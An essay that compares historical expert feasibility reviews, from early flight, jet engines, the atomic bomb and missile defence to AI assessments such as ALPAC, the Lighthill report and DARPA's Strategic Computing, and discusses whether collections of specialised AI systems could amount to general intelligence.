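Newcomb did find real weaknesses in the optimists' case, but he treated them as proof of the opposite. He argued that birds don't prove that human flight is possible, because a flying machine has to carry a 150-pound person to act as its brain. He also rejected the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". Langley's attempts to scale up his models to carry a man did fail twice in late 1903.

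### The weight of a gas turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and sends the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. The remaining energy can turn a shaft or leave as a jet. In 1938 a US Navy officer sent home an enthusiastic report on Swiss gas turbines for locomotives and power stations, and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such engines could drive ships. Simpson and Sawyer recount in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950) that an Academy committee studied the question for almost two years, judged the engines favourably for ships, and recommended a development programme.

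The committee is famous for the comments it added about aircraft in its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (10 June 1940). The report estimated the weight per horsepower at about 1.1 pounds for aircraft piston engines and 13 to 15 pounds for the lightest likely gas turbine. It said that getting a gas turbine close to the piston engines' figure seemed "beyond the realm of possibility with existing materials".

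A German jet had flown in August 1939, ten months before the report, though in secret. Britain's first jet flew in May 1941. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), its engine weighed 623 pounds, gave 850 pounds of thrust and drove the aircraft at 334 mph. Thrust in pounds times speed in mph, divided by 375, gives horsepower, so the engine produced roughly 760 horsepower and weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. This calculation slightly overstates its power because it uses the engine's rated thrust. By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer considered 2 pounds per shaft horsepower a conservative figure for a ship's booster turbines.

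The committee's engineers were able, but they missed by a factor of more than ten, probably in large part because of the question they were considering. The Swiss machines had to run for years on land, and so would a ship's engine. Aircraft could use engines that lasted only 500 hours, as Simpson and Sawyer note, so designers could build them much lighter. General Electric's turbosupercharger, which was already flying, used a small turbine spun by exhaust gas to feed compressed air to a piston engine. A history that NASA (2023) has put online credits much of its success to special alloys that could stand the heat. The committee's figure described a heavy kind of turbine, but the committee applied it to aircraft, for which people would build a different kind.

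An earlier American review made a similar mistake about fuel. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards concluded that jet propulsion would have no practical value, even for the military. *Exploring Unknown Technology* reports that he compared engines at 250 mph, the highest speed then expected, and found that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller (five times in NASA's account). It attributes the error to his assumptions, including that turbines would be as heavy as industrial ones, and finds no fault with his analysis.

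The assumed speed mattered a great deal. If an aircraft flies at speed u and its jet leaves the engine at speed V, the share of the jet's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft is about

2u / (u + V)

A jet speed of 2,320 feet per second gives a propulsive efficiency of 27% at 250 mph and 48% at 500 mph. Engineers at the government's Langley laboratory reworked Buckingham's problem for 500 mph in 1939 and 1940 and decided that jet propulsion deserved new experiments.

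### A favourable review of the same engine

Frank Whittle, the Royal Air Force officer who designed the British engine, had met the same pessimism. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), he recalled "a curious tendency" to assume that the low efficiencies of existing compressors and turbines were inevitable. The Air Ministry had turned him down because of the practical difficulties of gas turbines in general.

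In October 1935 a consulting engineer, M. L. Bramson, reviewed Whittle's design for a group of investment bankers. Engineering Case Library's *This Must Be Done!* reprints the report. Bramson recalculated each step and compared Whittle's assumptions with the best results he could find. Whittle assumed a compressor efficiency of 80%. Published tests had reached 73%, a manufacturer had reportedly measured 76% and 82%, and a leading French specialist thought designers could count on 82%. Whittle's target was therefore high but close to what had already been achieved.

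Whittle's critics expected 65% at best. Putting that figure into Bramson's calculation lowers the calculated thrust from 49 pounds to about 38 for each pound of air per second. The engine would have been much worse but still produced useful thrust. Recalculating in this way is a good test of a pessimistic assumption because it shows whether the weak component makes the design unworkable or only less attractive.

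Bramson wasn't neutral. He had introduced Whittle to the bankers and gave up a small stake to write the review. His method is still better than the Air Ministry's, because anyone could check the numbers he used.

Whittle had wanted to test the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine separately, but he couldn't afford it and built a complete engine instead. It ran under its own power at the first attempt, on 12 April 1937, although the compressor and combustion chamber both performed badly. Over the following months it reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750. The tests also showed that, because of how the parts were arranged, the combustion chamber was heating the air on its way into the compressor.

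### A bomb without its main ingredient

In 1940 the British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists, to find out whether anyone could make a uranium bomb in time to affect the war. Physicists had split uranium atoms, measured some of the relevant nuclear properties, and tried small-scale methods of separating the rare isotope uranium-235. Nobody had separated nearly enough of it for a bomb or produced a chain reaction.

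The committee connected these pieces by calculation. A lump of uranium-235 explodes only above a critical mass, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface. The physicists estimated that mass from the measurements, worked out how fast the lump would blow itself apart, and outlined a plant to produce the material. They wrote that they had begun "with more scepticism than belief", but in their report of July 1941 they concluded that the bomb was practicable. They estimated that it would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943.

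The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The committee had estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. The American plant that used the committee's preferred method cost around $500 million, and other methods had to supply part of the enrichment. The committee correctly predicted that the bomb would work, but it greatly underestimated the cost and expected the bomb more than a year and a half too early.

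It could be wrong about so much because the design tolerated errors. If the critical mass turned out larger than expected, the builders could use more uranium. An American review that November put the mass anywhere between 2 and 100 kilograms and still recommended going ahead. This fiftyfold uncertainty mainly affected how long the separation plants would have to run, whereas most proposals would fail if their central number were that uncertain.

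### The missile and its specification

By 1953 the US Air Force had an intercontinental missile, Atlas, in early development. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reviewed it along with two long-range cruise missiles and reported in February 1954. Large rocket engines and guidance equipment existed, but Atlas had to land within about 1,500 feet of its target, and its heavy warhead required an enormous rocket.

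The committee questioned the specification. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its power, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful does the same damage ten times as far away. With a hydrogen bomb aboard, the missile could miss by two or three nautical miles and still destroy a city. Relaxing the accuracy requirement made guidance much easier, and a lighter warhead let the designers cut the rocket's weight by nearly half.

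The light hydrogen bomb didn't exist when von Neumann's committee reported. The United States had exploded a device the size of a small building in 1952, and it began testing bombs that an aircraft could carry only weeks after the report. Von Neumann and his colleagues relied on weapons calculations that they had good reason to trust. They also insisted that the Air Force reorganise the project, because they doubted its current managers could deliver a useful missile in reasonable time. They thought such a missile was possible by the early 1960s. Atlas flew its full range in November 1958 and went on alert in 1959, though the early missiles were unreliable.

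### Two panels on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. A panel led by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, spent that summer planning a research programme. It concluded that powerful new technologies justified a major effort. These technologies included directed-energy weapons, which destroy a target with a laser or particle beam. That year an American laser carried on an aircraft disabled several small air-to-air missiles in flight.

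The panel favoured several layers of defence, each attacking the missiles at a different stage of flight. If three independent layers each miss 20% of the warheads, only 0.8% get through all three. But the layers would depend on shared software to track targets and assign weapons, and a fault in it could disable all of them at once. Nobody could have tested this software against a real attack, and the panel's specialists, who expected about ten million lines of code, warned that writing and testing it would be harder than any software task yet accomplished.

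The American Physical Society published its own study in 1987. A group of physicists and engineers, some with access to classified work, compared each beam weapon's demonstrated performance with what a defence would need. Chemical lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts but needed at least a hundred times as much power in a good beam to destroy rising missiles. Most other crucial elements also fell short by several powers of ten. The group added that the improvements had to be consistent with one another, so that a single system could meet every requirement. It didn't call the weapons impossible, but estimated that even an informed decision about them would need ten or more years of research.

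The two groups answered different questions, although people remember their verdicts as opposites. Fletcher's panel judged whether the research was worth doing, and the physicists judged whether anyone knew enough to predict the result, so they could both be right. Supporters who cited the panel as evidence that the shield would work went beyond its report. When the Pentagon closed the programme's original office in 1993, it had no beam weapon that could stop a mass attack. A laser on an aircraft destroyed a test missile in 2010, but the Pentagon cancelled that project in 2011.

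### Ignition, but not in 2010

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a small target containing a capsule of hydrogen fuel, which implodes until the nuclei fuse. In 2005 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the builders' plan to start trying for ignition in 2010. Ignition means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. The laboratory had fired the first few beams successfully, and smaller lasers had imploded capsules. Getting from these results to ignition relied heavily on computer simulations.

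JASON judged that success in the early attempts of 2010, "while possible, is unlikely". The full laser began work in 2009 and performed well, but the first ignition campaign ended in 2012 without ignition. The imploding fuel mixed with the capsule material and lost its symmetry more than the simulations had predicted. After ten more years of changes to the capsule and the laser pulse, a shot in December 2022 delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and released 3.15. (The laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the result didn't make fusion a feasible source of electricity.)

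### The verdicts in a table

The table sorts each verdict by what the reviewers expected and what happened to the thing they were judging.

| | It worked | It didn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable verdict** | Bramson on Whittle's engine (1935); MAUD on the bomb (1941); von Neumann's committee on the missile (1954) | Fletcher's panel on missile defence, as its supporters read it (1983); the builders' hopes for ignition soon after 2010 |
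| **Unfavourable or cautious verdict** | Newcomb on flight (1901–1903); Buckingham on jets (1923); the Academy on aircraft turbines (1940) | American Physical Society on beam weapons (1987); JASON on ignition in 2010 (2005) |

Several entries would be classified differently if the question changed. Buckingham may well have been right about 250 mph, and MAUD was wrong about 1943. JASON would be grouped with Newcomb if it had said that ignition could not be achieved at any date.

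### What separated the good reviews from the bad

Whether a review calculated the limiting quantity seems to explain much of why some reviews were right and others wrong. MAUD calculated the critical mass and Bramson the thrust, whereas Newcomb never calculated the power his machine would need. But Buckingham calculated fuel consumption and the Academy committee estimated weight per horsepower. Both were sensible quantities to choose, yet both reviews made mistakes, and the calculations made those mistakes look more solid. The better reviews used figures for the actual design, at the speed and for the purpose its builders intended.

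The difference between the good and bad reviews lies in how far the parts had to improve, not in whether reviewers relied on current performance. Whittle's critics treated the current performance of compressors as a ceiling and were wrong, but the American Physical Society also relied on current performance, and its caution has held up well. Whittle needed a few percentage points more than published tests had shown, along with a larger increase in compression. The beam weapons needed improvements of a hundredfold or more in several parts at once. The Academy's group thought it faced a gap of about twelvefold, which would have been a fair reason for doubt if its starting figure had applied to aircraft.

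Good reviewers did not wait for a test of the parts together, which complicates the general argument about components. The MAUD Committee had no such test, and von Neumann's committee accepted a warhead that nobody had built. The builders of the ignition facility did have joint tests of a kind, since smaller lasers had already imploded fuel capsules, but they were still years too optimistic.

Slack, or spare capacity to make up for a shortfall, explains these cases better. The bomb's designers could add uranium, and the missile's designers could accept a wider miss. The ignition facility had less slack, because its laser was a fixed size and a capsule that lost some symmetry could lose nearly all of its fusion yield. Missile defence fits less neatly. Its builders could in principle add more satellites, but this would help much less if an opponent responded with more missiles and decoys.

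Buckingham, who recommended against further research, can fairly be accused of confusing "not yet" with "never", as the pessimists often are. Newcomb didn't make that mistake. He allowed that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird, but he misjudged the present, since the materials and engines of 1903 were already good enough for flight. The Academy committee also limited its verdict to existing materials and the improvements it expected soon, and it was wrong within those limits.

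### The verdicts nobody quotes

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. An expert who wrongly calls something impossible makes a good story. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's claim against him only a few years after he made it. Few writers go back to an expert who correctly dismissed something that nobody then built.

Newcomb's own essays contain negative verdicts that have held up much better than the one about flying machines, but these don't appear in collections of bad predictions. In 1903 he also dismissed a plan for a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin shell. He wrote that no known material could resist the pressure, and nobody has yet flown such a balloon. In 1901 he sided with the scientists who had thought it absurd to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky.

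Suppose experts give 100 unfavourable verdicts, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. If later writers retell eight of the wrong ones and two of the right ones, their readers will think that experts who say "impossible" are wrong 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

Mistaken favourable judgements are also forgotten. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who chaired the US government's aeronautics committee, backed a rival American jet in which a piston engine drove the compressor. According to NASA's history, he wrote that he could not find "any flaw in their arguments". Even after learning of Whittle's progress on the turbojet, he expected the American design to prove at least as interesting in the long run. The Army cancelled it in 1943. Engineers had shown that it could work, but the turbojet was simpler and much further along.

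Studies that start from a list of forecasts avoid some of this bias. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Judges decided that slightly under half had arrived in time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, which Albright linked to steady, long-running trends in the underlying technology. Because the list includes only innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected, it can't show how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology.

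*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while expert forecasts contained the most events that eventually happened. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Neither study examines formal feasibility reviews, which usually concern a single large system and may be harder to get right. Still, the difference between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when fits the MAUD report, which was right about the bomb but wrong about the year.

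## Feasibility reviews of artificial intelligence

Governments have commissioned feasibility reviews of AI since the 1960s, usually when deciding whether to keep funding it. These reviews tend to mix a verdict on whether existing methods will soon produce a useful system with a verdict on whether anyone will ever reach the field's goal. A review can be right about one and wrong about the other, so it makes sense to score them separately.

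### ALPAC on machine translation

In October 1963, three American agencies that had been paying for machine translation, mostly from Russian, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964, the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM raised hopes for machine translation by using a computer to translate simple, selected sentences into good English, including one about making TNT from coal. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) printed these translations beside recent output from four systems that had translated an ordinary article on space biology. The 1954 translations were easier to read. One of the newer systems translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets", and two others printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word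 can mean either. The main change since 1954 was that researchers no longer chose which sentences to translate. Pierce later wrote that work with miniature models of language had proved seriously deceptive.

ALPAC also had measurements from a study that tested how well people read the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, and in machine output that an editor had corrected. The table compares readers of the machine versions with readers of the human translation.

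| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing improved the machine translations but eliminated the savings. The Air Force's machine system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for human contractors. A government translation service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words and was much faster.

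ALPAC concluded that nobody had yet produced useful translations of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of doing so. It also found little need for such translations. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government had spent some $20 million over ten years trying to automate work that cost it about $13 million a year. The committee admitted that its attitude might have been different if the need had been pressing, so its funding advice wasn't based only on feasibility.

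The ALPAC report was much less negative about fully automatic translation than its reputation suggests. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that such translation would one day be feasible and economical but thought nobody could say how soon. The committee agreed that researchers should continue the work for the sake of science.

The committee was right about the near term for at least ten years, and probably for about thirty, and Yngve was right about the goal. Nelson (1967) reported that few American institutions still had translation projects, and Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, wrote that computers still could not predict meaning. A Canadian system began translating weather forecasts in 1977, but forecasts use a small, repetitive vocabulary. Free online translation of general text became popular only in the 2000s, and today's language models translate scientific papers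 well enough for most readers.

ALPAC was also right to favour the more modest use of computers to help human translators. In a German trial, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text took 50% to 86% longer than those who had one. In Luxembourg, a computer searched stored texts for the sentences most like the one a translator was working on. Professional translators later adopted much the same technique, called "translation memory".

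### Lighthill's missing bridge

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and consulting. Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, sorted the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print.
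- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, such as models of vision or memory.
- B, the bridge between them, which he also called "building robots". It covered machines and programs that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job or modelling a brain.

The bridge between automation and studies of the nervous system was supposed to make AI a single field, with general ideas about intelligence that helped both. Lighthill found respectable, if disappointing, progress in the two areas but thought the bridge was failing.

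Lighthill's main evidence was which programs had worked. DENDRAL, which infers a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements, did well because its builders had given it a great deal of detailed chemistry. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs and relied on human-written formulas for judging positions. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems. His conclusion was therefore almost the opposite of the one today's optimists draw. If each success depends on knowledge useful only for its own task, a longer list of successes doesn't bring a general system any closer. He judged such a system "as remote as ever" and reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect one in the 20th century.

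He blamed the disappointments largely on the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has n choices at each step and looks r steps ahead, there are n^r possible sequences. With 30 choices and ten steps, that is about 590 trillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need almost 19 years to check them all. Faster hardware alone gains very little, because a computer a thousand times faster could look only two steps further in the same time.

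Programmers avoid most of this search with heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who commented on the report, gave the example of going to London first when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. But Lighthill argued that the intelligence belonged to the people who supplied the heuristics.

The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd at MIT. It held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carried out orders to stack them, and queried ambiguous orders. Lighthill admired the program, which did combine several abilities. But a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about this very small world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the program to a much wider one.

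### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose reply appeared with the report, said that B should stand for basic research. Its purpose was to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they had an immediate use. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. It ruled out blind search, but nobody could yet say how much good heuristics could achieve. He conceded that no solution was in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics.

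Donald Michie, who had founded an AI research group at Edinburgh, objected to treating robots as the bridge. Aerodynamics helps both aircraft engineers and people who study bird flight, and a wind tunnel is only equipment for testing it. He thought robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still primitive.

One narrow success that Lighthill praised was an automatic landing system that used conventional engineering and performed better than human pilots. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Conventional methods had worked because engineers had removed the difficult part of the problem. McCarthy argued that a system that had to find and land on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI.

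McCarthy also complained that the field had a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without explaining what made it possible. Such a paper adds to the list of demonstrated abilities but gives other researchers little to build on. He regretted that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions that failed, though he thought one of these methods would most likely prove adequate in the end.

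### How Lighthill's verdict has aged

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, and within that limit his main verdict was correct. He also predicted, largely correctly, that AI would split into specialities more closely tied to their applications than to each other. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) observed that an expert in computer vision might know rather little about language processing.

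Some of his narrower judgements were proved wrong sooner. He thought machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", but the US postal service was using neural networks to read digits in the 1990s. McCarthy, one of his critics, did no better on chess. He bet £250 that programs would improve much faster than they did by 1978, and lost. McCarthy also thought that master-level play would probably require programs to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas". But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with what JASON described as modest chess expertise and a spectacular amount of fast search.

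Lighthill's report damaged the field. An introduction to the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. A negative review can seem right because it stopped the work that might have refuted it, but that can't explain much of Lighthill's success as a forecaster. Michie estimated that American funding was at least twenty times as large as British funding, and American laboratories didn't build a general system by 2000 either.

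The argument later failed when neural networks trained on large amounts of data began to learn the heuristics that people had previously written by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, still searched through possible moves, but its networks had learned which ones were worth considering. Neural networks started as simplified models of nerve cells and became a tool of automation, so they did link the two sides. The link was a general method, much as Sutherland and Michie had expected, and owed little to robots.

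### DARPA's plan to join the parts

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made the inference from separate abilities unusually explicitly. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) listed recent advances in "many separated areas", including expert systems, vision, speech, computer design and chip manufacture, and proposed to exploit them jointly to create machine intelligence with unprecedented capabilities. The first five years would cost about $600 million.

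Roland's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), shows the programme's structure as a pyramid. Research tools and networks were at the bottom, followed by faster chips and then parallel computers. Above them came vision, speech, language and expert systems. At the top were three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for naval commanders. DARPA expected to assemble each system from modules, as a customer might build a video system from separate components.

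The planners derived the technical requirements from the applications. The vehicle's job determined what its vision module had to recognise, which determined how fast its computers had to be. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, planners set many of the original targets this way, such as understanding 10,000 spoken words in an office or 500 in a noisy place. This was better than collecting unrelated successes, because teams were building parts for a known system.

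The vehicle was meant to travel up to 50 km across country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The plan compared the vehicle's requirements with existing technology.

| | Available in 1983 | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | 2,000 on average | 6,500 |
| Rules processed per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Computer instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

Vision therefore needed computers at least 250 times faster than the most powerful conventional machines of the day. These new computers also had to weigh less than about 500 pounds and use under a kilowatt of power, which meant reducing weight, size and power use by factors of ten to ten thousand.

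DARPA calculated these requirements by scaling up laboratory experiments. That method gives a sensible estimate of computing power only if the laboratory programs already do the right thing and just need to do it faster. A program that mistakes a shadow for a log will still make that mistake on a faster computer. The planners saw some of this danger and insisted that each application test the technology at a realistic scale, in case it behaved differently outside the laboratory.

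### What happened to the vehicle

Time magazine reported that in tests the $900,000 prototype mistook shadows for logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got confused at intersections. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 km/h, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h on a road. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), it was supposed to handle changing light and shadows, obstacles, rough ground and vegetation, on and off the road, with all its computers on board.

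DARPA dropped the vehicle without coming close to that goal. The pilot's assistant didn't succeed as an integrated system either, and for decades afterwards most AI researchers worked on separate problems. According to War on the Rocks, the agency spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

The plan was wrong about what existing methods could do, at least over the decade it covered. Like the beam weapons that physicists assessed in 1987, it needed several parts to improve a hundredfold or more at once. But the goal was achievable. In a desert race that DARPA organised in 2004, no vehicle got further than about eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Even this was easier than the original task, because the organisers supplied the route as a list of coordinates, whereas the 1983 plan required a vehicle to work out its own.

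The sudden improvement between 2004 and 2005 also shows how pessimistic forecasts can go wrong. A forecaster who counted only completed courses would have seen no success until 2005, when five vehicles finished.

### Three official reports on general AI

By 2016 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large data sets, had transformed image and speech recognition. Three American reviews considered whether this progress was bringing general AI closer, and all three treated general AI as distant.

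The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, gave the firmest verdict in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It found that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress, and it agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. The panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (2016), which looked ahead to 2030, said in a passage JASON quotes that no machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" existed or was likely to be developed in the near future.

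JASON, the scientific advisory group that had correctly doubted that fusion ignition would happen by 2010, reported to the Pentagon on AI in January 2017. It described a revolution in AI but saw no sign of one in general AI, which it thought the new methods might affect "only modestly". Its main example was Go. In 1997 a newspaper had predicted that a computer victory at Go would show that machine intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. JASON replied that AlphaGo had won by combining neural networks, search and learning from practice, without any breakthrough in general cognition.

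That was a fair objection to inferring general intelligence from one game, but the verdicts on methods were soon outdated. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Developers train such a model mainly to predict the next piece of text. Although that task looks narrow, by about 2020 a single model trained this way could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple programs. By December 2026 general-purpose models also interpret images, prove theorems and finish long software jobs. Although the White House report's claim about extending narrow systems was a reasonable summary of the past, it was a poor guide to even the next five years.

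The verdicts on general AI itself are harder to judge. "At least decades" can't be proved right before 2036, and whether current models already prove it wrong depends on how much unfamiliar, unsupervised work a general system must be able to do. But anyone who took the phrase to mean that AI would stay narrow until the 2030s was badly misled. The Stanford panel's statement has held up better, partly because it was more about goals than ability. Today's agents can pursue a goal for hours, but a person usually sets it.

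### The tip bag and the self-driving car

JASON also made a forecast that proved much more accurate than its main conclusion. It printed a street scene with an accordion player and observed that no machine at the time could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. But it saw no clear line between such questions and what computer vision could already do, and thought deep learning might be able to answer them if it had data covering enough human activity. Models that accept images can now discuss such questions.

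The group had therefore identified much of what would make AI more general, namely training on data about a wide range of human activity. It probably missed the implication because it treated general AI as a separate research area, which was small and had had little success. Most of the progress towards broad ability came from the much larger field of AI research outside that area.

JASON was too pessimistic about general AI but too optimistic about self-driving cars, a narrower system whose parts had impressed it. It wrote that policy was now a greater obstacle to introducing the cars than technical readiness, and gave much of the credit to deep learning. Its evidence included an error rate of about 3% for computers "captioning" images, compared with 5% for people. Those figures match the results of ImageNet, a contest in which programs choose labels from a list of 1,000 categories, which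 is easier than writing a caption and very different from driving. A driverless taxi service opened to the general public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area, and expanding to other cities took years of further engineering.

JASON's warning about reliability has held up longer than either forecast. It described an experiment in which a network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers altered the image too slightly for a person to notice. JASON concluded that nobody could know how such a network would respond to every possible input, and that engineers would struggle to verify it as they verify ordinary software. Networks have since become much larger and far more capable, but engineers still can't predict every input on which one will fail.

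## Whether a collection of special skills can be general intelligence

DARPA's planners expected to assemble machine intelligence from modules. The inference from separate abilities similarly starts with a list, A1 to An. Such lists are still in use, as in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

A list of skills can be a good test of general intelligence without being a way to build it. A decathlon tests an athlete in ten events, but a team of ten specialists is not a decathlete. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligence is more like one athlete with many abilities or a team of specialists.

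### Minds with parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a collection of specialised parts can make up a general intelligence. He described a mind as a huge number of simple processes, none of them intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place, while a "builder" process does little more than switch them on and off. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby developed a related view, "massive modularity", in which the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems, such as detecting cheats.

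Both views offer a precedent for general intelligence with specialized parts, but it is weaker than it first appears. Minsky's processes are far smaller than a skill like translation. Evolved mechanisms also developed together in the same brains, so selection could fit them to each other, whereas AI teams working separately on unrelated goals have no comparable process for fitting their systems together.

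Jerry Fodor accepted part of this view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought perception was modular because it can't use what the rest of the mind knows. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

Fodor argued that central reasoning, by which people decide what to believe, differs from specialised modules because it may draw on any belief. Suppose a witness says she recognised a burglar by moonlight. A detective who went fishing that night might remember that there was no moon, though nobody would have listed fishing trips in advance as relevant to burglary. People also judge a belief partly by how well it fits everything else they believe, which a module that can use only its own information could not check.

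Defenders of modularity can reply that people only ever consult a few of their beliefs, quickly, and often miss the one that matters. But something has to choose those few, and it must be able to reach any of a person's beliefs, which is most of what Fodor claimed.

Fodor concluded that nobody knew how to explain reasoning in which any belief can bear on any other as computation. Language models make his conclusion less convincing, because any passage in the text a model is processing can affect how it handles any other. But they do this within one network, not by joining specialized modules that are closed off from one another. Fodor's argument is therefore now a poor reason to doubt general AI, but still a decent reason to doubt that combining separately built modules would produce it.

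### A service for every task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a general system that needn't resemble a mind. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence is a large and growing set of services, each performing some kind of task. He pictured the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has developed yet. A system could represent every task and service as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar things, and assign each task to the service with the most similar list. Online shops already match customers to products this way.

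Drexler argued that knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. Organic chemists and financial managers can train in parallel because neither needs much of what the other learns, and a company that employs both can do things that neither could do alone. He also cited a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts all had the same design but specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles.

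That network is weaker support than it seems, because its experts were trained together, under one manager and towards one goal. It shows that a single training process can produce specialists, but not that specialists trained separately can work together. Drexler also found it "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge, which is much easier to imagine now. His model can include a language model as one very large tile, but if one tile covers most of the space, the tiling explains little of the generality.

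In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents, none of which is general on its own, with complementary skills. They reason that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and that shared communication standards let these specialists delegate work to one another. Their main concern is safety, since such a network might become general without anyone noticing.

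One example is a group of agents that can produce a financial report although no member could do so alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary.

Agent A has the hardest job to specify. If it follows a fixed procedure, the group can only write financial reports. But an A that can direct the group on any unfamiliar job is already close to being general itself. A single general-purpose agent with search and code tools can now play all four parts. Tomašev and colleagues reply that when no agent has the required skill, the group can split the task further, reframe it or collaborate, perhaps without any central orchestrator. Human institutions do this all the time. But splitting a task helps only if each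 piece is something a member can do, and finding such a split is often the difficult part.

Their criterion for recognising a patchwork is that the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. This is a demanding test of whole jobs, but fewer tasks count towards it when the best member improves and the network does not. Suppose a network can do 900 of 1,000 varied tasks and its best member can do 200 of them, including everything the other members can do. Then 700 tasks count. If the best member improves until it can do 850 and the network can still do the same 900, only 50 count. The criterion therefore identifies generality that comes from cooperation, and a forecaster interested in generality from any source needs a different one.

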